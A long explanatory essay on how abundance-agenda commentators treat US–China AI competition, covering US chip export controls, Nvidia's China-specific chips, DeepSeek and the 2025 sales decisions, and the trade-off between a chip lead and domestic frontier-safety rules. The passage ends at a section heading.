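# US–China competition and chip export controls in abundance commentary on AI

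## Who the abundance writers are and what chip export controls restrict

The abundance agenda is the position in American politics that prosperity depends on making it easier to build housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology, and on a government able to deliver them. Many of its supporters cite competition with China as a reason to build faster. Several have also taken a side on whether American companies should sell China the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power, or compute, behind modern artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful of those chips to China, and until January 2026 its stated policy was to refuse most applications.

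Both arguments often rest on a race framing, the idea that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one side will win. This idea can lead writers to opposite views on domestic safety rules. Testing and licensing seem dispensable if a month's delay might let China win, but if chip controls keep China well behind, the United States could use some of its lead time for safety.

### The agenda and its writers

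Noah Smith's *Book review* of *Abundance* (2025) traces the agenda to two articles. Late in 2021, Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, called for a "supply-side progressivism". Four months later, Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at the *Atlantic*, called for an "abundance agenda". After noticing they were making the same argument, they wrote *Abundance*, which came out in March 2025. They criticize their own side, arguing that Democrats fund housing, clean power and trains but run cities and states where little of it gets built. Thompson said in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that he first thought about medical supplies, housing and energy, and only later saw how the idea applied to science and technology. The book's opening picture of America in 2050 includes AI and drones that deliver anti-aging pills, according to Boston Review's *The Real Path to Abundance*.

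Abundance writers' diagnosis is often called vetocracy, a word the political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised for a system in which so many parties can block or delay projects that little gets built. Smith says European and Asian countries forbid harms such as building on an endangered species' habitat. American legislators did too, he says, but they also let almost anyone sue a developer and make it prove in court that it has complied. The threat of a suit adds delay and cost even to projects that nobody sues. The diagnosis also covers contracting rules that steer public work to small or favoured firms, and the outsourcing of government functions to consultants and nonprofits with no reason to save money. In the spring of 2025, Thompson granted on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, that the rules had responded to real harms: filthy rivers and air, and construction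 that ignored the poor people in its way. He thinks they now obstruct the clean energy that environmentalists want.

Critics have found the agenda vague about remedies. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, whom Smith quotes at length, could not tell whether Klein and Thompson wanted modest zoning reform or deregulation across the board. Smith replies that they would take whichever gets the houses built. Roosevelt Forward's *“Abundance” Thinkers Asked Many of the Right Questions in 2021* argues instead that the agenda doesn't explain how anyone would win the political power to carry it out. For AI, Teachout's question matters more. The vetocracy critique applies to rules that let many separate parties stall, so people who accept it can still disagree in good faith about a rule that lets one agency say no.

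Smith, who writes the economics newsletter *Noahpinion*, had made similar arguments in several posts before the book appeared. His main criticism of the book is that its authors are too polite to their opponents. Matthew Yglesias, who founded *Vox* with Klein and others and now writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, attacked restrictive zoning in his 2012 book *The Rent Is Too Damn High*, a decade before the abundance label existed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp launched in 2022, works on faster permitting, skilled immigration and science funding, and its staff also write about data centres and chip exports.

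Dan Wang is an abundance writer only loosely. He is a research fellow at the Hoover History Lab who studies Chinese technology and manufacturing, and he wrote *Breakneck* (2025). When he joined Klein and Thompson on ChinaTalk, he pressed Thompson on why the abundance agenda needed anything beyond the old New Deal. He also raised, as a question for American policymakers, whether the United States is better off if China is richer or poorer.

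### Why AI chips matter

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training finds good values for them by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers after each pass. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

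Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, makes different demands on chips than training does. A single answer needs only a few chips, but a popular service produces billions of answers, and the bottleneck is often how fast a chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory. If a country is short of chips, its companies may be unable to train the best models, or they may train a good one and be unable to serve it to many users. Training now also uses inference, because developers train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts.

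In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire writes that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, doubling roughly every six months. He also makes the much stronger claim that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States is ahead, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Much of the case for chip controls depends on that claim. If it is right, selling the chips gives up the only advantage the United States has, but the sales would do less harm than he thinks if American firms also lead in algorithms or talent.

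### Chips, and the machines that make them

American export controls come in two kinds. Chip controls cover finished AI chips such as Nvidia's, and equipment controls cover the machines needed to make advanced chips, especially the lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, imposed both in one document on October 7, 2022.

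The United States needs allies to control chipmaking equipment, because American firms do not make all the critical machines. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Biden administration negotiated terms with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls with American ones. American firms still sold China $4.2 billion of less advanced equipment in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021, not counting sales through third countries. The controls mostly constrain advanced chipmaking. McGuire reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot get past the 7-nanometre generation of production technology. Nvidia last used that technology for the A100, a chip from 2020.

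Controls on chipmaking equipment are less controversial than controls on the chips themselves. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, his commentary on an argument between Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, finds almost nobody who wants to sell China the equipment. He thinks there is a dispute over selling chips only because the equipment controls have worked. His reasoning is presumably that if China could make its own advanced chips, it would have little need for Nvidia's.

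### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a military reason for the chip controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. McGuire describes the goal as maximising America's AI advantage over China. These aims only partly overlap, and much of the later argument comes from people judging the controls by one or the other.

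The 2022 rule caught a chip that passed two tests at once. The first was speed of communication: the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second was processing power, as a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches it exactly, as does one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, whose links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, does 312 trillion at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, so BIS had in effect set the limit just below the A100.

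Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS regulates them through what it calls a foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to an item made abroad if certain American technology or software was used to produce either the item or the plant that made it. Nearly all advanced chips meet that condition.

The seller applies for the licence, and the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal through three levels of committee and then to the President. The committees must finish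 within 90 days of the application, but the President has no deadline. The statute's text on GovInfo forbids any fee for considering an application. This provision came up in 2025, when the government arranged to take a share of Nvidia's China sales.

The outcome of a license application usually depends on the default BIS applies. In 2022, BIS set a "presumption of denial" for chips bound for China, which required applicants to overcome an expected refusal. BIS has since clarified that officials may approve individual cases. In January 2026, it moved some chips to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

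Export controls are far from vetocracy, in which many parties can block or delay government action. Congress exempted them from the usual duty to publish a draft and hear objections first, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its first restrictions into force the day it released them and took comments afterwards. Companies complained that the rule was too complex and the notice too short. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS answered that a six-month wait would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

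### How Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it met both criteria, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by making a chip that missed one. Within weeks Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Computing's *Nvidia offers a slower chip for China that complies with US sanctions* quotes the company as saying, correctly, that the chip met "the US government's clear test". Nvidia then slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its AI model.

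BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. According to CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the communication test because Nvidia had designed around it. It kept the 4,800 limit and added a lower one of 1,600 to stop buyers from using large numbers of weaker chips instead. On its own, the lower limit would have covered old chips and gaming cards, so BIS paired it with performance density, a measure of how advanced a chip is, calculated by dividing its score by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Some data-centre chips below those thresholds can be sold to China only after the seller gives BIS 25 days' notice and waits for an answer. This rule covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at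 least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

The rules now covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were both just under the limits. The company had sharply reduced the chip's processing power but kept its memory fast, so it was poor for training but fairly good for inference. In 2025 officials first required a licence for the H20 too and then approved its sale, the first of the sales decisions that divided Washington.

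This history can be read as showing that a numerical limit encourages companies to design chips that score just below it, and that BIS will always be a year behind. It can also be read as showing that the limit achieved its purpose, because Chinese buyers ended up with a much weaker product each time. The A800 fits the first reading better because it kept all of the A100's processing power, while the H20 fits the second.

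The 2023 revision also restricted sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a licence to export an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would probably grant one if the buyer there belonged to the French firm OVHcloud. Chinese companies could still pay foreign cloud providers for time on chips they could not buy.

### Four things a government might require at home

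Chip controls apply to sellers, whereas frontier-safety rules would apply to the developers of frontier models, to prevent catastrophic harm. There are at least four kinds of frontier-safety rules, and they differ a good deal in how much they slow a company down, though people often argue about them as if they were one thing.

Disclosure means that a developer must publish its safety plans, or report its test results and accidents to the government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. Disclosure takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

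In pre-deployment testing, the company, an outside evaluator or a government laboratory checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its public release. How strict the requirement is depends on what happens after a bad result. If the company may release the model anyway, the requirement is little different from a disclosure requirement.

Licensing reverses the default, so a company may not train or release a model until the government agrees. A model licence raises the same questions as a chip licence: who applies, who decides, how long they have to decide, and whether the presumption is approval or denial. The burden could range from mild, with a presumption of approval and a 30-day limit, to close to a ban, with a presumption of denial and no limit.

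A mandatory delay requires every developer to wait a fixed time, regardless of test results. The best-known proposal is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A mandatory delay is also the requirement that conflicts most directly with the race framing, since each month of waiting shortens the US lead by a month unless Chinese developers wait too.

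In practice these overlap. A testing law that lets officials block models that fail is also a licensing law, and a licensing office that never answers applications imposes a delay. Export law can also cover the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS proposed requiring licenses worldwide for the weights of advanced models (the numbers that training produces), but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the same administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer.

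## 2022 to spring 2025: China as a reason for America to build

Abundance writers bring up China to make three points, often in the same conversation. China shows that a country can build quickly. Fear of China gets Democrats and Republicans to vote for the same spending. And China is the rival that might reach advanced AI before the United States does.

Commentators usually cite trains as evidence of how fast China builds. China has built about 31,000 miles of high-speed line in two decades and intends to have nearly 40,000 by 2030, according to High Speed Rail Alliance's *A New History of High-Speed Rail Takes on a Familiar Question*. On ChinaTalk in the spring of 2025, Thompson wanted to know how China builds trains and bike paths so fast. Savage, in *The Abundance faction doesn't understand Chinese economic development*, draws on the economist Isabella Weber to argue that American observers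 wrongly credit a heavy-handed state unconstrained by regulation. Weber points out that many countries are authoritarian, and presumably more of them would have fast trains if that were enough. This objection makes it harder to know what America should copy.

The standard example of China's effect on Congress is the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which put $52.7 billion into the domestic semiconductor industry (Steinfeld, 2025). In the spring of 2023, Klein interviewed the historian Chris Miller for The Ezra Klein Show episode *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (2023). Klein described a race between the United States and China for the strongest and earliest AI, and said that whoever controls semiconductors controls the future.

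What these writers say about trains and Congress doesn't establish that there is an AI race. A Chinese railway takes nothing away from an American one, and Japan's would serve equally well as an example. Fear of China might move Congress even if the fear were baseless. Arguing that there is a race requires three more claims, none of which rail mileage supports: that China is pursuing the same kind of AI, that whoever gets it first keeps some lasting advantage, and that American policy can change who gets it first.

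A country that wants to learn from Chinese manufacturers might invite them in, while one that sees China as its rival in AI is more likely to keep its own technology at home. Klein was curious about a proposal by his *New York Times* colleague Thomas Friedman for joint ventures with Chinese manufacturers in the United States, like those with Japanese carmakers in the 1980s and 1990s.

The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* argues for building AI data centres faster in America, partly by citing the state-owned Bank of China's commitment of $140 billion to such centres. It also argues that American companies would capture the value of leading the field and that American security agencies could protect the best models from theft. The commercial gain would be just as valuable to America if China were building no data centres.

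### China in *Abundance* and on ChinaTalk

In the introduction to *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson (2025) discuss China as a supplier. After the pandemic, they write, policymakers warned that America could not depend on China for critical goods in a conflict. They list the CHIPS Act among policies that broke with recent decades, and leave open whether it will work. The introduction also covers AI, in a picture of 2050 that doesn't include a victory over China. In that picture, AI has made people so productive that most finish a week's work in a few days on full pay, and society shares the profits because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge.

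Schneider said on ChinaTalk that Klein had told him by email that the book originally had more about China. Klein said that competition with China "fundamentally motivated" a big portion of it, as he and Thompson acknowledge at the end. Thompson said it was primarily about narrow American questions, such as why the country can't build houses or clean energy. Both can be right, since Klein was talking about the book's motive and Thompson about its subject. But Klein's list of what America must get better at included manufacturing, construction, deployment and innovation, not AI.

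Klein also claimed that the return of American industrial policy was "100% about China", and that it would not have happened without China. This probably overstates China's role, since he and Thompson recall in the book that Biden's economists wanted more chips because shortages were delaying the production of cars and computers and adding to inflation. China may still explain why Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act, which is the part Klein cares about most.

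Thompson's version was more optimistic. Scholars use the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger when a new power threatens to displace an old one. Thompson proposed a "Thucydides stimulus", in which the rival's arrival gets the older power to think differently, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in the 1950s. He would rather the stimulus came from curiosity about how China builds than from fear of China. Sputnik doesn't fit that preference well, because fear of Soviet missiles drove much of the American response.

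He also took up the historian Gary Gerstle's theory that an internal crisis and an external threat together produce a consensus that both parties accept for decades, as the Depression and the spread of communism produced the New Deal order. Thompson thinks the free-market order that followed is now in decline, and offers abundance as a successor. Under Gerstle's theory, abundance would need an external threat, and China is the obvious candidate.

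Klein was much less sure about China than his book's motive might suggest. He called his philosophy of China "quite weak" and said that American policymakers don't understand the country either. He doubted that increasingly harsh policies were working, or that anyone in Washington was checking whether they were. He also thought the American right had come to envy China so much that it was ready to throw away American strengths, such as the dollar's dominance, to get more factories.

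He cites Chinese competition as a reason to build faster, but he also treats the AI race as a source of danger. He asked whether the race was doing either country any good, and said both governments were willing to disregard other concerns to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. He still worried about AI safety, although he thought it had become "somewhat gauche" to say so.

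Schneider objected that Klein's audience was hearing too little about the Chinese system. Klein's few guests on China had mostly taken one side, while Schneider estimated that about 90% of China specialists took the other. Schneider considers China an ideologically driven state, and put the chance of a "deeply Leninist and expansionary" government there in the coming decades at 25% or more. Klein answered that he had interviewed officials who defended the controls, and that he gives time to the other side when he suspects a consensus is wrong. He then asked how a better understanding of the Chinese Communist Party's objectives would change Schneider's trade policy.

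That is a good question about tariffs, but it works less well for AI, where China's intentions matter a great deal. An American slowdown would concede some advantage if Beijing wants AGI as badly as Washington does, but much less if Beijing mainly wants better factories.

### Klein's questions to Ben Buchanan

On March 4, 2025, Klein had put some of these worries to Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Klein said he believed the people who told him AGI was two or three years away. Washington seemed to agree only that America must get there before China, and he asked why.

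Buchanan replied that AGI would bring economic, military and intelligence advantages. His main example was hacking, where much better AI would help a country break into networks and defend its own. Klein said he understood why America wouldn't want China "way ahead", which is a much weaker claim than that America must be first. He was frightened that AI was maturing during a superpower rivalry, which led each side to rush to hand decisions to systems it didn't understand.

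Buchanan shared the worry and used it to defend the chip controls. He said the controls slow China down without requiring America to speed up. That creates a lead, which he would ideally use for safety and for coordination, perhaps even with China. Klein pointed out that Buchanan was no longer in power. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the officials who create a lead can't make their successors use it for safety. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the usual response to new technology was too risk-averse.

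Klein then asked whether the controls had made China a more intense competitor. He called it "pretty damn antagonistic" to cut a large country off from the chips needed for the next era's central technology. Buchanan said that refusing to sell something is not a declaration of war, and that rival powers often misread each other. Klein thought the Chinese had read America correctly. Buchanan mentioned that he had also flown to Geneva to talk to Chinese officials about AI safety. It is hard to say who was right because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

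Klein got a clearer concession from Buchanan on Nvidia. Buchanan had argued that every advanced chip sells anyway, and that Nvidia's stock had risen tenfold since October 2022. Klein asked him to answer the strong version of the company's complaint, that losing China shrinks its market in the long run. Buchanan agreed that it does, but said national security was worth the loss.

At home, the Biden administration had asked for little. It required the leading laboratories to share their safety test results, which some chief executives told Buchanan took an employee a day. He argued that safety can make an industry grow faster. Americans were reluctant to travel on the early railroads because of the crashes, until air brakes and better signals made them more willing. Klein offered the counterexample of nuclear power, whose advocates think regulation nearly kept it from developing. He admitted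 that he didn't know how to get the balance right.

He was also frustrated that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was about to arrive, yet had almost nothing to propose except chip controls. Buchanan answered that it was reasonable to see AGI coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. That may be so, but a lead that provides time for safety is more useful if the government knows what it would do with that time.

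### Smith's test for Trump

Smith, by contrast, clearly supported the controls. In December 2024, Noahpinion's *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out* called them "pretty much a pure test" of the incoming president's China policy. Smith argued that Trump could cancel them without Congress and few voters would notice, so his decision would show whether he wanted to stand up to China. Smith considered tariffs a weaker test because they might be bluster or cover for a retreat.

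Smith had reasons to be suspicious of Trump. Trump had turned against a law forcing the sale of TikTok and had attacked the CHIPS Act, which Smith considers the most successful thing America has done for its industrial base in over half a century. Trump's adviser Elon Musk depended on a Tesla factory in Shanghai. In his first term, Trump had also lifted export controls on the Chinese company ZTE, reportedly as a favour to Xi Jinping. Smith returned to the test in January 2026 in Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working*.

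Smith connects China's skill at building to a contest over chips only through a claim about war. He thinks China's factories would let it win a long conventional war and its leaders want to reduce America to a second-rate power. In his view, America probably can't catch up in quantity, so it needs better weapons, which depend on chips. He later developed this into an argument about deterrence. The purpose of a lead in chips, on this account, is defence, and Smith doesn't mention using it for safety in his December post.

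The test is too simple. A president can loosen controls one chip at a time, as Trump did when his officials approved sales of the H20. Someone might also favour sales as a way to compete with China rather than give in to it. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, has argued, perhaps wrongly, that it's better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own.

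### The DeepSeek shock

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Dean Ball, then a researcher on AI and progress at the Mercatus Center, wrote that it was the first to publicly match o1, OpenAI's best model of this kind, and that it cost users 27 times less. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) reports that DeepSeek put the training cost of the model r1 was built on at $5.5 million, a figure that leaves out the chips, the data centre and the staff. Nvidia's stock fell 17% on January 27.

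Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers who were short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

Ball and Smith both disagreed. Ball pointed out that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were close to the chips American labs used. More importantly, he thought, the controls were never likely to stop a single company from matching a particular model. He saw them as an attempt to keep China short of the computing power it would need to use AI across its economy and armed forces. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, had made a similar case shortly before r1 came out, on ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s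 before the rules tightened. Heim expected the controls to take effect slowly, and to limit how many users a company could serve, perhaps to one million instead of ten million, before they stopped it from training a good model.

Miller, a guest on the same podcast, brought up evidence that doesn't fit so well with a chip shortage in China. Renting AI chips reportedly cost less there than in America. Apart from ByteDance, the big Chinese technology companies weren't raising their spending on AI infrastructure as American ones were, perhaps because they lacked customers more than they lacked chips.

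Smith relied on ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, in which Heim and Sihao Huang cite a fourfold compute disadvantage that DeepSeek had acknowledged. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that a twofold gap in how efficiently it used data doubled this again. But those figures measure the extra computing DeepSeek needed to reach a given result, not how many chips the controls kept from it. Liang also said that his problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips, which is better evidence for Smith.

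In January 2025 it was fair to say that the controls needed more time. This was also a prediction, which Ball made explicit. He said the gap could widen again as American companies installed Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and that serving models to millions of people would strain China more than training a model had.

In his Noahpinion post on DeepSeek, Smith declared the "go slow" approach to AI safety rules doomed. He meant Biden's reporting requirements and SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for major disasters and that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He argued that American law can slow only American companies, and that China would use the delay to take the lead. He still wanted the government to pay for monitoring and for research on aligning AI with human needs.

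This argument is hard to reconcile with others in the same post. Smith also argued that companies can copy one another's models quickly, so a technical lead in AI doesn't last. In a footnote, he dismissed the idea that superintelligence would immediately set off a war, noting that America had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did and never attacked it. If leads are short and don't settle much, a few weeks of testing can hardly cede the technology to China. The reporting rule required even less work, if the chief executives Buchanan cited were right that it took a day. Liability might well have been a greater burden, as Smith said. He could also answer that China would not be as restrained with a lead as America was in 1945.

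Ball worried about state AI laws. Analysts expected states to consider as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025, and he singled out a group of bills against algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased decisions by software, that would burden companies with paperwork. The Texas version would have created a regulator with very broad powers. His objection is close to the vetocracy complaint, and he mentioned the race with China only at the end, when he warned that bad state laws could make talk of American decline more realistic. He also opposed bans on publishing the weights of advanced models until those models became capable of real harm. His case against a patchwork of state laws is not a reason to reject a single federal testing rule.

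### The companies that promoted the race

Technology companies had been warning about China for years before DeepSeek. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these warnings back to 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before release, would let China take the lead.

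AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* links the abundance agenda to the story of a race with China, calling the agenda "a very convenient tool" for large AI companies that want to justify their growing energy use. Faster permits do benefit these companies, but they also benefit the wind farms and apartment buildings that Klein and Thompson had in mind, and a company's interest in an argument doesn't make the argument false. Companies also use the race to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic has used it to call for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

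Transformer has better evidence on what China is trying to do. China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research centres that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

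If this account of Chinese policy is right, it weakens Smith's claim that China would seize the lead as soon as America slowed down. The claim could still be true, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI and could try to take the lead without orders from Beijing.

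## 2025: why critics of permitting supported permits for chip sales

The US government changed its policy on chip sales several times in 2025. Each time, people who wanted fewer permit requirements for power lines and apartment buildings had to decide what they thought of requiring permits for chip sales.

### The diffusion rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Chinese companies had been buying chips through third countries and renting computing power there, and BIS wanted to stop both. The Congressional Research Service describes three tiers of countries: the United States and 18 partners were exempt; China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial; and most others could buy chips within limits.

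Dean Ball explained those limits a day later in *Diffusion Confusion*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A company in a middle-tier country could import about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Four departments would vote on each larger order, and a tie would mean refusal. A company that accepted strict security standards could get up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.

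Ball complained that "rules beget rules". The 2022 controls didn't cover the A800, so BIS rewrote them in 2023. Buyers then got chips through Singapore, so BIS wrote another 168 pages, and Ball expected the next rules to cover inference chips. The controls had grown by most of a thousand pages in three years without a vote in Congress. He also thought the 168-page rule mainly locked in a lead that American companies would probably have won anyway.

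Ball compared the controls to Britain's former ban on exporting textile machinery. Americans memorised the designs, built their own machines and sold them to the customers Britain had turned away. Yet Ball didn't call for repeal. American AI companies were already short of chips, and he imagined Sam Altman telling a reporter that OpenAI's models would be bigger or cheaper if Nvidia hadn't sold a million chips to China. He doubted that politicians would tolerate that for long. Replying to a reader on Hyperdimensional, he said he was sceptical that AI safety or military supremacy required the rules, and had only meant that they seemed politically unavoidable. That forecast may be right, but it does little to help a government decide which controls to keep.

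The Institute for Progress (IFP) was more worried about a gap in the rule. In a submission to the White House early in 2025, it calculated that smugglers could obtain 100,000 H100s by setting up 60 shell companies and having each order the 1,700 chips that needed no licence. It proposed lowering the limit for suspected smuggling hubs but keeping it at 1,700 for chips that can report their location. IFP also admitted that broad bans could weaken American firms abroad and push supply chains away from American technology.

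In May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. Cooper (2025), in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", which is close to what Ball had written. ITIF, an industry-minded critic, objected instead in *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) that the rule capped sales to 120 countries, including Israel and India, and left those markets open to Chinese suppliers.

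### The H20, blocked and then sold

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress asked BIS to stop Nvidia from shipping about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. BIS had set its limits when training mattered most, but the H20 ran finished models 20% faster than the banned H100. IFP thought the sale was probably illegal already, because the rules forbade exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. To stay under the supercomputer threshold, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres. Soon after IFP published this, Nvidia disclosed that the government had invoked the same restriction.

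IFP also argued that Nvidia was "supply-constrained, not demand-constrained". Several customers wanted every chip the company could make, so each H20 made for China used production capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American buyer.

The block lasted about three months. In July the administration said Nvidia could resume sales, and in August it approved them on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* calculated that the government would receive $2.25 billion if Nvidia sold $15 billion worth of chips, and noted that the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service also pointed to the statutory ban on licence fees.

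IFP had itself suggested in its submission that Congress let BIS charge modest licence fees to pay for enforcement, since a single smuggled shipment had been worth almost double the bureau's enforcement budget. Unlike a share of the proceeds, which gives the government a reason to approve a sale, an application fee brings in the same money whether officials approve the sale or refuse it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a regulator later banned purchases. IFP suspected that Beijing might also be holding out for something better.

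### The B30A

The better chip was Nvidia's B30A. Press reports said it would have half the processing power and half the memory speed of the company's flagship B300, at about half the price. In an October IFP paper, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) argued that halving a chip's performance achieves little when buyers link thousands together. They calculated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster for about 20% more, a difference Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

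The paper then estimates how much new computing power each country would get in 2026. It assumes that American firms make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, that Chinese firms make 167,000, and that American buyers take three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China. If no American chips reached China, the United States would get 31 times as much new computing power as China. The other scenarios each have two versions. Under elastic supply, factories make extra chips for China. Under inelastic supply they can't, so each chip sold to China means one fewer for other buyers.

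| What China gets in 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips only (4% of US production) | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned chips | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned chips | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Sales by the whole US industry (31% elastic, 45% inelastic) | 1.6 times | China ahead, 1.1 times |

The paper's summary compares an advantage of 31 with one of less than 4, which exaggerates the effect of a sale. The 31 assumes no smuggling, but IFP's own 2024 estimate is that about 4% of American chips leak to China. From that more realistic baseline, the modest sales scenario cuts the advantage by about two thirds. The 26% in that scenario is based on China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The bottom row assumes that Google and Amazon, which normally only rent out their own chips,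 start selling them to Chinese firms or put large data centres in China.

Supporters of the sale, including Nvidia, argued that it would take customers away from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. In their IFP paper, Adamson and colleagues answer that Huawei couldn't serve those customers anyway. They cite five outside estimates that put Huawei's 2025 output at between 1% and 4% of American production, and they expect Beijing to steer buyers to Huawei whatever America sells. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* disagrees about the numbers, saying Chinese chipmakers are expanding fast and will soon compete abroad. The IFP paper has more detailed evidence, but that evidence rests on models of factory capacity that few people outside China can check.

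IFP co-founder Caleb Watney called the chips the "essential bottleneck input" for the era's most important dual-use technology, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. In early November the White House refused to allow B30A sales to China, but approved sales of the older H200 a month later.

Ball was more comfortable with controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips. In his statement to a House subcommittee that autumn, reprinted in *Artifacts of a Busy Week*, he said only that the wisdom of chip controls was a matter of vigorous debate. He wanted Congress to deal with equipment, where American firms such as Applied Materials lose sales to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that can still sell China much the same tools. IFP's paper also recommends tighter equipment controls, including a ban on selling China the older lithography machines that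 can still make 7-nanometre chips.

### The GAIN AI Act

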